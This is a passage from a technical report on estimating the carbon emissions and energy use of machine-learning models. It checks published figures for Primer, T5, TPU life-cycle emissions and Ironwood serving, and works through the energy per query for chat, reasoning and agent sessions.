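Published inputs allow readers to find mistakes. So and colleagues used an automated search to find Primer, a variant of the Transformer that needs less training. They then trained two models with 1.9 billion parameters, one with the standard design and one with the new one, and calculated the emissions of the pair:

2 × 343 watts × 71,800 hours × 1.08 × 0.055 tCO2e per MWh = 29.26 tCO2e

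The left side comes to 2.93 tons, so the printed result is ten times too high. The two runs used 49.3 MWh at the machines and 53.2 MWh with overhead, and 5.5% of 53.2 is 2.93.

The inputs are all plausible, so an error in one of them is an unlikely explanation. The paper describes 512 chips running for about 140 hours per model, which is 71,680 chip-hours. The standard model's operation count implies that its chips ran at 42% of peak speed, which is normal. The power is similar to PaLM's, and the carbon intensity is close to LaMDA's.

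The mistake affects one of the paper's arguments. Primer reached the same quality as the standard design with a third of the computation, and So and colleagues calculate that this saved 9.75 tons in a single training run, 4.7 times what the search had emitted. That saving is two-thirds of half of the mistaken 29.26 tons, so it is also ten times too high. The correct saving for one training run in Oklahoma is 0.98 tons, less than half of the 2.06 tons the search emitted.

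It did save more energy than the search used, about 18 MWh compared with about 6. The search ran in Georgia, where electricity had an hourly matched carbon intensity six times as high as Oklahoma's. So and colleagues recognise that the location distorts the emissions comparison, and they also compare the number of operations, where the saving is 9.24 times what the search used. The misplaced decimal point does not affect that result.

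A second calculation in the paper, which scales T5's total to three smaller training runs, is also slightly off. The printed factors give 9.15 tons, but the paper reports 8.54 tons.

### How accurate online calculators were

In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared the results from two online calculators with their own location-based figures. They included runs on GPUs as well as TPUs and chose the location nearest to the real one. A ratio of 1 in the table means the calculator's result matched their figure.

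| Calculator | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Emissions Calculator (Lacoste and colleagues) | 0.53 | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Green Algorithms | 0.91 | 2.42 | 1.48 |

A geometric mean is an average in which an estimate that is double the correct value cancels out one that is half the correct value. The first calculator was therefore nearly right on average, but its estimate for a single model could have been 47% too low or 64% too high. Green Algorithms mostly overestimated emissions.

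The settings matter as much as the choice of calculator. The Green Algorithms paper gave 164 tons for Meena. Patterson and colleagues got 85 tons from the same calculator by selecting Google Cloud in Virginia. Google's figure, for Georgia, is 96.4 tons.

This comparison has limits. Both calculators may have changed a good deal since 2021. The reference values and the first calculator's TPU power values both came from Google. Neither calculator could estimate hourly matched emissions, which Patterson and colleagues say can be up to ten times lower.

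### An error budget for T5

T5's published values give 46.5 tCO2e. The error budget in the table below shows how much this result could change when one uncertain factor varies and the others stay at their published values. Each range covers what an outsider might reasonably assume without the exact figure.

| Missing information | Range assumed | Emissions (tCO2e) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
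| Exact training time, rounded to 20 days | 19.5 to 20.5 days | 45.3 to 47.7 | 1.05 |
| PUE of the particular Google campus | 1.04 to 1.15 | 43.2 to 47.7 | 1.11 |
| Power of this run on TPU v3 | 245 to 310 watts | 36.8 to 46.5 | 1.27 |
| Training time, worked out from operations | 30% to 50% of peak speed | 34.6 to 57.7 | 1.67 |
| Region | 98 to 579 g per kWh | 8.4 to 49.4 | 5.9 |

Location affects the estimate most, by a wide margin. The range in the last row covers Google Cloud's US regions, and Taiwan's 545 g is near the top of that range. An outsider who assumed the model was trained in Oregon would have underestimated emissions by a factor of more than five, even with every other figure correct.

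If the developers name the location and publish the chip-hours, power becomes the largest remaining source of error. Power in the four TPU v3 training runs that Patterson and colleagues measured has a standard deviation of 10% of the average. If the PUE is uncertain by 3% and the carbon intensity by 5%, the combined uncertainty is about 12%, because independent errors partly cancel and combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For T5, that gives a range of roughly 41 to 52 tons, assuming the carbon intensity is for the right year.

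Mistakes can change the estimate more than any of these uncertainties except the location. Mistaking cores for chips doubles the estimate to 93 tons, and using the design power of 450 watts raises it to 67.5 tons. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of emissions from machine learning, lists that design power and infers that TPUs use more energy on average than the GPUs in its sample. But the most popular GPU in the survey, the V100, averaged 325 watts when measured in whole machines, compared with 283 for TPU v3.

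Another risk is counting the host twice. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a current method for GPUs. Researchers meter only the chips, multiply by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment, and then multiply by PUE. T5's 310 watts already includes the host, so applying the 1.74 would raise its estimated energy use from 85 to 148 MWh.

An emissions estimate can look more accurate than it is when errors in its inputs partly cancel. Someone who knew only T5's chip-hours might use the design power of 450 watts, the US average PUE of 1.59 and the US average carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour. The energy estimate would be 176 MWh, about twice the correct figure. The emissions estimate would be 75 tons, only 61% too high, because the carbon intensity is too low for Taiwan and offsets part of the energy error. Checking the energy separately would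 reveal the larger error.

These ranges exclude the work done before the final run. Adding the 50% to 100% suggested earlier for development would raise T5's total to between 70 and 93 tons, a bigger change than any likely error in its power or PUE would cause.

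## Estimating from the number of operations, with manufacturing included

Multiplying a model's operation count by Google's compute carbon intensity (CCI) gives a second estimate of its emissions. CCI comes from Schneider and colleagues' life-cycle study of five TPU versions. It also includes emissions from making the hardware, which the training estimates so far have left out.

### What the life-cycle study covers

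Schneider and colleagues estimate emissions per machine, meaning a host and its four or eight TPUs. They count emissions from extracting raw materials, making the parts, shipping them to the datacentre, running and cooling the machine for six years, and disposing of it. They also add a share of the emissions from constructing the datacentre, which they spread over 20 years and divide among machines by energy use.

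The study leaves out racks, network equipment outside the machine, separate storage, ordinary servers, users' devices, the construction of power stations and the electricity lost in transmission. Recycling could offset up to 4% of the embodied emissions, but the study does not count this reduction.

The manufacturing figures are modelled, not measured at a factory. Google combined a simulated chip factory, developed by the research institute IMEC, with its own data on chip sizes, faulty chips and countries of production. It keeps many of those inputs secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Google's figures, 208 to 585 kg of CO2e for making and transporting a TPU, are still an improvement on what came before. An earlier study of the BLOOM language model had to use 150 kg per GPU, a value described as "arbitrary" in its original source.

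### Embodied emissions per chip-hour

Dividing a chip's embodied emissions by the 52,560 hours in six years gives an hourly rate that an estimator can multiply by chip-hours. The kilogram figures below are per chip and include the chip's share of the host and the building.

| TPU version | Building (kg) | Host (kg) | TPU (kg) | Total (kg) | Grams per chip-hour | Share of lifetime emissions, location-based | Share, market-based |
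|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 59 | 119 | 208 | 386 | 7.3 | 11% | 25% |
| v5e | 59 | 106 | 238 | 402 | 7.6 | 11% | 26% |
| v6e | 109 | 260 | 323 | 692 | 13.2 | 11% | 24% |
| v4 | 117 | 210 | 366 | 693 | 13.2 | 10% | 23% |
| v5p | 218 | 299 | 585 | 1,101 | 20.9 | 9% | 20% |

These totals are per chip, although Verheyden and Eeckhout describe them in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure* as the footprint of a server with eight TPUs. This is clear from the study's own example, in which making and transporting a v5e machine emits 2,748 kg, or 344 kg for each of its eight chips, and the building adds 59 kg.

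The embodied share depends on the accounting method because the method changes only the electricity emissions. Over six years, a v4 chip's electricity causes 6,187 kg of emissions at Google's location-based factor for 2023 and 2,301 kg at its market-based factor. The chip's 693 kg of embodied emissions is 10% of combined electricity and embodied emissions with the location-based factor and 23% with the market-based one. Schneider and colleagues round the market-based operational share to 70%, which implies 30% embodied, but their table gives 20% to 26%. With hourly matching, the embodied share for v6e is about 18%. If clean energy covered 90% of Google's consumption in every region, hour by hour, that share would be nearly 60%.

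The six-year life is an assumption. If Google retired v4 machines after four years, manufacturing emissions would rise from 13.2 to 19.8 g per chip-hour, and their share of the location-based total would rise from 10% to 14%.

At the six-year rate, manufacturing adds about 111 tons for PaLM's 8.4 million chip-hours on TPU v4. This raises the local-grid estimate of 1,400 tons by about 8% and the hourly matched estimate of 254 tons by about 44%. Ignoring manufacturing therefore leaves out a larger share of total emissions when the electricity is cleaner.

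Manufacturing appears to account for a much larger share of emissions in company reports. Alphabet's figures for 2025, which Ernst & Young reviewed, include 9.0 million tons for a category that consists mostly of capital goods such as servers and buildings, compared with 2.8 million tons of market-based emissions from purchased energy. David Patterson, a co-author of the life-cycle study, explains the discrepancy in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Companies usually count all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year they buy it, while a life-cycle study spreads them over the machine's working life. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports high manufacturing emissions. The life-cycle approach is fairer for a single model, since other jobs will use the same chips afterwards.

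### How Google calculates CCI

CCI, in grams of CO2e per exaFLOP performed, has two parts:

operational CCI = kWh per exaFLOP × carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh)

total CCI = operational CCI + embodied CCI

Counters record each chip's operations over the same five-minute intervals as the fleet power readings described earlier. Schneider and colleagues excluded machines with missing readings.

The published CCI also adjusts for how busy the machines were, because newer TPUs tend to be busier and busy machines emit less per operation. The adjustment gives more weight to chip versions that are rare at a given level of activity. If 30% of the machines at some level are v4 and 70% are v5p, each v4 reading gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, and each v5p reading gets 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.4. The adjustment reduces v5p's advantage over v4 from 24% to 16%. It makes the comparison between chips fairer, but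 it also means the published CCI is not a plain average of what the fleet emitted.

The CCI columns are in grams per exaFLOP, and the last column is a calculation explained below.

| TPU version | kWh per exaFLOP | Embodied CCI | Operational CCI, market-based | Operational CCI, location-based | Total, market-based | Total, location-based | Implied share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
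| v4i | 2.53 | 114 | 346 | 929 | 460 | 1,043 | 13% |
| v5e | 2.16 | 103 | 295 | 793 | 398 | 896 | 11% |
| v6e | 0.86 | 38 | 118 | 316 | 156 | 354 | 11% |
| v4 | 1.93 | 79 | 263 | 709 | 342 | 788 | 17% |
| v5p | 1.65 | 58 | 225 | 605 | 283 | 663 | 22% |

An estimator can use the energy column to replace Google's average carbon intensity with that of a particular grid. The column already includes datacentre overhead, so multiplying by PUE would count it twice. Multiplying 1.93 kWh by 366 g/kWh gives 706 g, almost exactly the published 709 g, which includes a PUE of 1.10.

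These rates apply only to TPUs. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses a similar rate to estimate emissions for published models, most of them trained on GPUs, and finds significant differences between families of chips.

### GPT-3 on TPUs

Schneider and colleagues illustrate CCI with GPT-3, a hypothetical example because OpenAI trained the model on GPUs. Training took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 314,000 exaFLOPs. At 342 g of CO2e per exaFLOP, the same training on TPU v4 would emit 107 tCO2e by market-based accounting, with 25 tons embodied and 82 from electricity. The location-based total would be 247 tons. On v5p, the market-based total would be 89 tons.

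The published energy figures give reason to doubt that a real training run would emit this much. Removing the overhead from 1.93 kWh leaves 1.75 kWh at the machine. A v4 chip and its share of the host draw 292 watts on average, so they take six hours to use that much energy. One exaFLOP in six hours is 46 trillion operations per second, only 17% of the chip's peak. Across the five TPU versions, the calculated speeds range from 11% to 22% of peak. The method seems sound, because these speeds also reproduce the ratios between versions that Schneider and colleagues publish, such as 2.18 for v5p over v4.

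Such low averages are unsurprising for a fleet that includes idle machines and a lot of serving. A well-run training job is faster than the fleet average, and its power rises much less than its speed. The table below recalculates the example from chip-hours and includes embodied emissions in the totals. It uses the 365 watts (v4) and 680 watts (v5p) suggested earlier for training, a PUE of 1.10 and Google's 2023 carbon factors.

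| Chip and method | Chip-hours | Energy (MWh) | Market-based (tCO2e) | Location-based (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4, CCI | 1,890,000 (implied) | 606 | 107 | 247 |
| v4, 40% of peak | 793,000 | 318 | 53 | 127 |
| v4, 50% of peak | 634,000 | 255 | 43 | 102 |
| v5p, CCI | 866,000 (implied) | 518 | 89 | 208 |
| v5p, 40% of peak | 475,000 | 355 | 58 | 140 |
| v5p, 50% of peak | 380,000 | 284 | 46 | 112 |

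CCI gives 1.9 to 2.4 times as much energy as the calculation from chip-hours for v4, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much for v5p. By CCI, v5p is 17% better than v4, but in the chip-hours calculation it would use about 12% more energy at equal utilisation. That 12% is within the error of the power values, but it suggests that much of v5p's advantage in the fleet came from running closer to its peak.

Real training runs on TPU v4 support the lower estimates. According to *GLaM* (2021), Google's sparse model GLaM used 456 MWh to train on 600 billion tokens, with a measured system power of 326 watts per chip. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that at most 95 billion of GLaM's parameters are active for each token. By the usual rule, training took 3.42 × 10^23 operations, so GLaM used about 1.33 kWh per exaFLOP and ran at 27% of peak speed. Using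 the fleet's rate of 1.93 kWh per exaFLOP would have overestimated its energy by 45%. The standard Transformer that So and colleagues trained for comparison with Primer drew 343 watts per chip at 42% of peak speed, or about 0.9 kWh per exaFLOP.

Even an older chip can use less energy per operation than the v4 average. *LaMDA* reports 451 MWh for 3.55 × 10^23 operations on TPU v3, or 1.27 kWh per exaFLOP. Using the higher power of 340 watts suggested earlier would raise this only to about 1.5 kWh per exaFLOP.

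For a large pretraining run on v4 or v5p, then, 45% to 70% of the published energy per exaFLOP is a more realistic range than the full figure. The full figure is better for dividing the fleet's total emissions among all its users, because their shares have to include emissions from idle hours. It may also suit post-training and serving, which usually run at lower utilisation.

### Two measured jobs

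Schneider and colleagues tested CCI on the two post-training jobs whose power they had measured. They counted only the intervals in which every machine was in use at least 80% of the time. Emissions are market-based, and the last column is for one machine out of 32.

| Job | TPU version | Fleet CCI | CCI during the job | Grams of CO2e per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | v5e | 398 | 310 | 0.044 |
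| Reinforcement learning | v6e | 156 | 184 | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning | v5e | 398 | 249 | 0.418 |
| Fine-tuning | v6e | 156 | 142 | 0.307 |

For reinforcement learning, moving from v5e to v6e cut CCI by 41% and emissions per step by 39%, so CCI predicted the saving well. For fine-tuning, CCI fell by 43% but emissions per step fell by only 27%. Schneider and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work. Dividing emissions per step by CCI gives the number of counted operations per step, which was nearly 30% higher on v6e for the same fine-tuning job.

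One possible cause is *padding*, extra zeros that fill v6e's larger matrix-multiplying circuits. Another is recomputation, in which a chip repeats some work to save memory. The rule of six operations per parameter per token excludes both. If the counters include this work, combining the rule with CCI misses some emissions, which would offset part of the overestimate for training.

The fleet's CCI would have overestimated emissions from the two v5e jobs by 28% and 60%. For v6e, it would have underestimated emissions from reinforcement learning by 15% and overestimated those from fine-tuning by 10%. These percentages are uncertain because the printed emissions per step imply a carbon intensity of about 123 g per kilowatt-hour at the machine, whereas a carbon intensity of 135 g and a PUE of 1.10 should give 149 g. If the jobs' CCI values contain the same discrepancy, they are about 15% too low.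 The comparison between v5e and v6e would hardly change, because the discrepancy would affect both.

### The 2026 update

The April 2026 update by Huang and Patterson uses data from January 2026. Ironwood's market-based CCI is 3.7 times better than v5p's. Embodied emissions make up 23% of Ironwood's market-based total and 8% of its location-based total. Electricity accounts for the other 195 g per exaFLOP of the location-based total, which is therefore about 212 g per exaFLOP.

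Jouppi and colleagues estimate that embodied CCI improved by about 3.8 times. Since an Ironwood chip in the fleet performs about five times as many operations as a v5p chip, its embodied emissions should be roughly 1,101 × 5 ÷ 3.8, or 1,450 kg. Over six years, that is 28 g per chip-hour.

The location-based figures for the two older chips got worse. The study from 2025 used Google's carbon factor for 2023, and the update used the one for 2024, which Elsworth and colleagues give as 345 g per kilowatt-hour. Dividing by the factors shows the change in energy:

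| TPU version | Operational CCI, 2025 study | Operational CCI, 2026 update | kWh per exaFLOP, 2025 study | kWh per exaFLOP, 2026 update (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 709 | 793 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| v5p | 605 | 712 | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Ironwood | – | 195 | – | 0.57 |

Operational CCI rose by 12% for v4 and 18% for v5p even though the electricity became slightly cleaner, so energy per operation must have risen more, by 19% and 25%. Lower utilisation is the most likely reason. Schneider and colleagues observe that older TPUs are generally less busy, perhaps because work moves to newer ones, and by 2026 v4 and v5p were the older chips. The embodied figures also suggest lower utilisation. Jouppi and colleagues give v5p's new market-based total as 265 g. At the 2024 market-based factor of 94 g per kilowatt-hour, 194 g of that comes from electricity and the remaining 71 g is embodied, up from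 58 g. Unless Google revised its manufacturing estimate, the average v5p chip was doing almost a fifth less work. Huang and Patterson mention only "small variations" between measurement periods, and adding Ironwood to the group may also have changed the weighting.

Despite this, v5p's market-based total fell from 283 to 265 g, because Google's market-based factor had dropped from 135 to 94 g. The same drop explains much of the progress that Huang and Patterson report for two other chips:

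- The total for v5e fell by 43%, from 398 to 228 g. Replacing the old carbon factor with the new one would have lowered it to 308 g with no change in the machines, so just over half of the fall comes from accounting. Higher utilisation, which Huang and Patterson name as the driver, can explain only the rest.
- The total for v6e fell by 20%, from 156 to 125 g. The new carbon factor alone would have lowered it to 120 g, so v6e machines apparently became slightly less efficient.

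Market-based CCI will probably fall again when Google applies its 2025 factor, about 65 g. An estimator should therefore record which year's factor a CCI value uses, or start from kilowatt-hours per exaFLOP and choose the factor separately.

The Ironwood rate probably overestimates training energy too. At 0.57 kWh per exaFLOP, the GPT-3 example would use about 178 MWh. Estimating the same run from chip-hours, at 40% of Ironwood's 16-bit peak and 930 watts per chip, gives 97 MWh.

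Total emissions can rise even as CCI falls. Verheyden and Eeckhout combined the figures for v4i, v5e and v6e with an estimate that training computation for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year. In their calculation, the monthly footprint of the installed chips is 359 times as high six months after v6e's release as it was six months after v4i's. With a constant amount of work, it is 1.44 times as high, because the older chips keep running. The 359-fold increase assumes that the fleet grows at the same rate as the largest training runs, but Google's fleet may not.

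### Number formats and sparse models

CCI counts 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point operations equally, although 8-bit operations take less energy. A fleet that switches to 8-bit numbers therefore gets a lower CCI, but a model that still trains in 16 bits gets no benefit. If half of the operations behind Ironwood's 195 g per exaFLOP used 8-bit numbers, and each took half the energy of a 16-bit operation, a job that used only 16-bit numbers would emit 260 g per exaFLOP, a third more than the average.

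Google has not published the real mix. Huang and Patterson credit 8-bit formats with part of the improvement in CCI. Ironwood runs twice as fast with these formats, while v5p gains no speed, so some of the factor of 3.7 may come from using 8-bit formats. But they describe the fivefold increase in operations per chip as a comparison of 16-bit operations, so it is unclear how they counted the 8-bit work.

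Huang and Patterson also credit sparse models, but these reduce the number of operations, not the emissions from each one. Schneider and colleagues make this point about efficient algorithms in general, noting that CCI would ideally stay the same if every job needed 10% fewer operations and 10% less energy. Sparse models can raise CCI because routing tokens to experts uses more energy (about 10% more, based on Morrison and colleagues' measurements) but adds few operations to the count. Two models with the same CCI can also differ greatly in emissions per token, so CCI is a poor way to compare models.

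## Estimating the energy of serving from published speeds

Developers seldom publish how many chip-hours they spend on serving a model. However, chip makers and independent testers do publish how fast particular chips serve open models, whose parameters anyone can download. An outsider can turn such a speed into energy in two steps:

joules per token = chips × system power per chip (watts) × PUE ÷ tokens per second

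watt-hours per answer = joules per token × tokens per answer ÷ 3,600

A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same formula for GPU machines.

Some testers count only the tokens a model writes, while others report "total" tokens, which include the prompt. Both lines of the formula have to use the same count. In the Ironwood test below, eight of every nine tokens are in the prompt, so dividing by the total speed and then multiplying by the answer's length alone would give a ninth of the correct energy.

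### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first processes the prompt, a stage called *prefill*, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called *decoding*. The two stages use the chip very differently because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before calculating with them.

According to Google, an Ironwood chip can read 7.37 trillion bytes from memory per second and perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It can therefore do about 626 operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit parameter, which is one byte. Each token needs two operations per parameter, so the chip must use every parameter it reads for about 313 tokens to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

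Prefill easily passes that threshold. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decoding, each token depends on the one before, so a chip serving a single user has to read all the active parameters from memory to produce each token, and its arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time.

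*Batching* reduces this waste. The chip writes one token for each of many users in the same step, so they share the energy of reading the parameters. The calculation below estimates the saving for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the model in the Ironwood test. Google's *Systems engineering playbook* describes it as a sparse model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. The full set takes up about 400 gigabytes of memory. The calculation assumes a PUE of 1.09 and a machine with four chips that each draw 930 watts, the value suggested earlier for a busy Ironwood chip with its share of the host.

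| Users served in one step | Parameters read | Shortest reading time | Energy for the step | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 0.6 milliseconds | 2.3 joules | 2.3 joules |
| 256 | 400 GB | 13.6 milliseconds | 55 joules | 0.2 joules |

With 256 users, the tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly the whole model. They read 23 times as much as they would for one user but process 256 times as many tokens, so the energy per token falls by a factor of 11. In a dense model, where every user needs the same parameters, it would fall by a factor of 256. Real steps take longer than these minimum times because the chips also exchange data and read their stored record of each user's text, called the *KV cache*.

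The KV cache also limits batch size. Google's engineers found that one early arrangement, which copied parts of the cache onto every core, left room for only about 200 simultaneous requests instead of the planned 512.

Measurements on GPUs confirm that batching greatly affects energy use. Oviedo and colleagues compare two tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, after adjusting both to the same number format. The test without batching or specialised serving software used about 1.01 Wh per query, while the one under production-like conditions used about 0.05 Wh.

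### Ironwood with many users and with few

Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party serving tests of Ironwood in September 2026. The tests used software that Google's engineers had helped prepare. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The estimates here use 8,192 and 1,024.

With 256 requests in progress, each user received 20 tokens per second, and each chip processed 9,364 total tokens per second. For 100 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues give only a cost, $0.181 per million total tokens. Their comparisons with NVIDIA's chips imply that they priced an Ironwood chip at $1.21 an hour. The hourly prices of $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300 in SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* lead to the same figure. At $0.181 per million, $1.21 pays for 6.7 million tokens, so the chip must process that many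 in an hour, or about 1,860 per second.

| Step | Many users | Few users |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for each user | 20 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second |
| Requests in progress | 256 | about 8 (est.) |
| Total tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 1,860 (derived) |
| Power per chip, with host and PUE | 1,014 watts | 1,014 watts |
| Energy per total token | 0.108 joules | 0.545 joules |
| Energy per request of 9,216 tokens | 0.28 Wh | 1.40 Wh |

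The same model on the same chip uses five times as much energy per request when it serves each user five times as fast. Users of the slower service also wait longer for a reply to begin, 5.4 seconds on average. Operators choose a setting between these extremes and seldom disclose it. The datacentre research firm Uptime Institute likewise warns in *The problem with energy per token* (2026) that a cluster's output can vary widely with its configuration and use.

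The power value is the least reliable input. Chips serving few users may draw less than 930 watts because much of their arithmetic hardware is idle. At the estimated fleet mean of 745 watts, the second request would use 1.12 Wh instead of 1.40 Wh.

Software also changes the result. Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers made Qwen3.5 run 3.1 times faster on decoding-heavy work and 4.7 times faster on prefill-heavy work, using the same chips. If power stayed the same, energy per token fell by the same factors, so a speed that is a few months old can be badly out of date. The September tests also omitted two techniques that could save more energy. One is *speculative decoding*, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them all while reading its parameters only once. The other is running prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips, which Google has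 done for Gemini for years.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark keeps its machines fully loaded throughout, but a public service has quiet hours and needs spare machines for failures and sudden peaks. The spare machines draw power while idle.

Oviedo and colleagues multiply their total for a large GPU service by 1.31, which adds 8% for demand that varies between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day, 10% for networking and 10% for spare machines. Uneven demand adds more energy per answer on TPUs, because an idle TPU machine draws a little under half of its working power, compared with about a quarter for the GPU machine in their calculation. At an average load of 75%, the TPU machines would use about 87% of their full-load energy to do 75% of the work, or 16% more per answer. The TPU network adds less, perhaps 3%. With the same 10% for spare machines, the multiplier for TPUs is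 1.16 × 1.03 × 1.10, which is also about 1.31.

With this factor, the two requests in the Ironwood example use 0.36 and 1.8 Wh. If the average load were 50%, the factor would be about 1.7. An estimate based on the fleet's mean power and all assigned hours does not need the factor, because it already includes idle time.

The 930 watts also includes the host, but many published energy figures do not. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that figures based on all the power provided for a system, including cooling, are not interchangeable with figures based on sensors in the chips. The Boettiger Lab, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes live figures for its own language models using only GPU sensors, which it estimates capture 70% to 85% of a server's power. It reports carbon per token both with idle time included and for busy minutes only, so readers can see how much idle time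 adds.

### Short answers, long reasoning and agents

The test's 8,192-token prompt is much longer than an ordinary question, so applying the result to other requests requires separate energy rates for input and output tokens. The Boettiger Lab cites a study of 32,500 measurements in which an output token took 10 to 30 times as much energy as an input token. For the 0.28 Wh request, a ratio of 20 gives 0.035 joules per input token and 0.70 joules per output token. Ratios from 10 to 30 give between 0.54 and 0.77 joules per output token.

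The reading rate should stay about the same for the service with few users, because even one long prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. Almost all of the extra energy then goes to writing, at about 4.6 joules per token.

Oviedo and colleagues take a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300 as an ordinary chatbot query. For *reasoning* models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, they use 5,000 output tokens. On Ironwood, with many users, the ordinary query takes:

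(500 × 0.035 + 300 × 0.70) ÷ 3,600 × 1.31 = 0.08 Wh

The long one takes:

(500 × 0.035 + 5,000 × 0.70) ÷ 3,600 × 1.31 = 1.3 Wh

The long query therefore uses about 15 times as much energy. For models with more than 200 billion parameters on older H100 GPUs, Oviedo and colleagues get medians of 0.31 and 3.91 Wh, a factor of about 13.

Both calculations probably underestimate the energy used in the long case. A long answer fills more of the KV cache and occupies it for longer, so fewer users fit in a batch. In the speeds that Oviedo and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 405B, a machine with eight H100s processed 4,572 tokens per second when answers had 2,048 tokens, but only 2,911 per second when answers had 4,096. Oviedo and colleagues assumed no further slowdown for longer answers.

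A small share of long queries can account for most of a service's energy use. If 10% of queries are long, the two Ironwood results give an average of 0.20 Wh per query, 2.4 times the average if all queries were short. Oviedo and colleagues find nearly the same increase, from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours) a day for a billion daily queries. They chose 10% because long queries then account for roughly half of all tokens, in line with a 2026 study of 100 trillion tokens handled by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models.

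Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, points out that public discussion mostly concerns the median query. An *agent*, however, carries out a task by calling the model repeatedly, reading files or running programs between calls, and each call resends the conversation so far. Ibarra and colleagues describe sessions with tens or hundreds of these calls. The Boettiger Lab quotes OpenRouter data showing that programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. It also cites a 2026 study of software-writing agents in which input made up 53.9% of all tokens. Code review used 59% of the tokens in that study.

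Suppose a coding session has 60 calls, each with a 20,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of output. The model receives 1.2 million prompt tokens and writes 30,000. Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so the chips can reuse the KV cache instead of processing the text again. SemiAnalysis reports that in its collection of agent sessions, more than 95% of prompt tokens came from the cache. At 95%, the chips need to process only 60,000 prompt tokens.

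| Task | Prompt tokens processed | Tokens written | Many users (Wh) | Few users (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 300 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Long reasoning | 500 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Agent session, 95% cached | 60,000 | 30,000 | 8.4 | 51 |
| Agent session, no cache | 1,200,000 | 30,000 | 23 | 66 |

With caching, the session uses about 100 times as much energy as a short answer. This is within the range of 62 to 137 times that the Boettiger Lab quotes from a 2025 study of two agent methods, but the agreement is partly luck because the number and length of the calls are assumptions. At Google's 2025 location-based average of 347 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, emissions are 0.03 g for the short answer and 2.9 g for the cached session.

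Caching also makes speeds from agent tests unsuitable for estimating the energy of ordinary queries. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison* lists 32,347 tokens per second for a B200 on agent sessions with 4-bit numbers, while Ibarra and colleagues measured 8,903 on single requests with 8-bit numbers. Despite the difference in precision, much of the gap probably comes from cached tokens, which count towards the total but need little computation.

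Very long prompts can also use more energy than a fixed rate per token suggests, because standard models compare each token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated in February 2025 that a query with 10,000 input tokens used about 2.5 Wh and one with 100,000 used almost 40 Wh, or about 16 times the energy for ten times the input. In three-quarters of its layers, Qwen3.5 uses a method that takes less computation, so its energy use should rise more slowly as prompts get longer.

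Counting operations, as in the previous section, gives a weak check on estimates of serving energy. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the test's 9,216-token request takes about 3.1 × 10^14 operations. At Ironwood's fleet average of 0.57 kWh per exaFLOP, that is 0.18 Wh, half of the 0.36 Wh estimated from speed. For the short answer, the operations method gives 0.016 Wh, a fifth of the estimate from speed. The fleet average understates the energy of decoding because it includes training and prefill, which perform far more operations per joule.

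### Adding a share of training

To include training, an estimator divides the training energy by the number of answers the model gives before its developer retires it. Each answer's share depends almost entirely on the model's popularity. The Boettiger Lab cites 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, and Clark (2025), in *How much energy does AI actually consume?*, repeats an unconfirmed figure of over 50 GWh for GPT-4. The table spreads these amounts over one year of use at three hypothetical levels of demand, the highest matching the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT queries reported in July 2025.

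| Answers per day | Answers in a year | Share of 1,287 MWh | Share of 50 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 365 million | 3.5 Wh | 137 Wh |
| 100 million | 36.5 billion | 0.035 Wh | 1.4 Wh |
| 2.5 billion | 913 billion | 0.0014 Wh | 0.055 Wh |

At the highest level of demand, even 50 GWh of training adds less energy to each answer than serving does. At 0.31 Wh per answer, serving would use that much energy in about 65 days. At a million answers a day, training accounts for most of the energy per answer, whichever total is correct. Adding 50% to 100% for development raises the training energy assigned to each answer by the same percentage.

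Dividing training energy by tokens instead of answers is fairer when lengths vary, since an agent session uses the model far more than a short question does. The number of answers is unknown until the model retires, so anyone making an earlier estimate has to state the forecast they used. A share of training energy belongs in a model's total footprint, but not in a decision about whether to ask one more question, because the developer has already used that energy.

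### How far off the estimate could be

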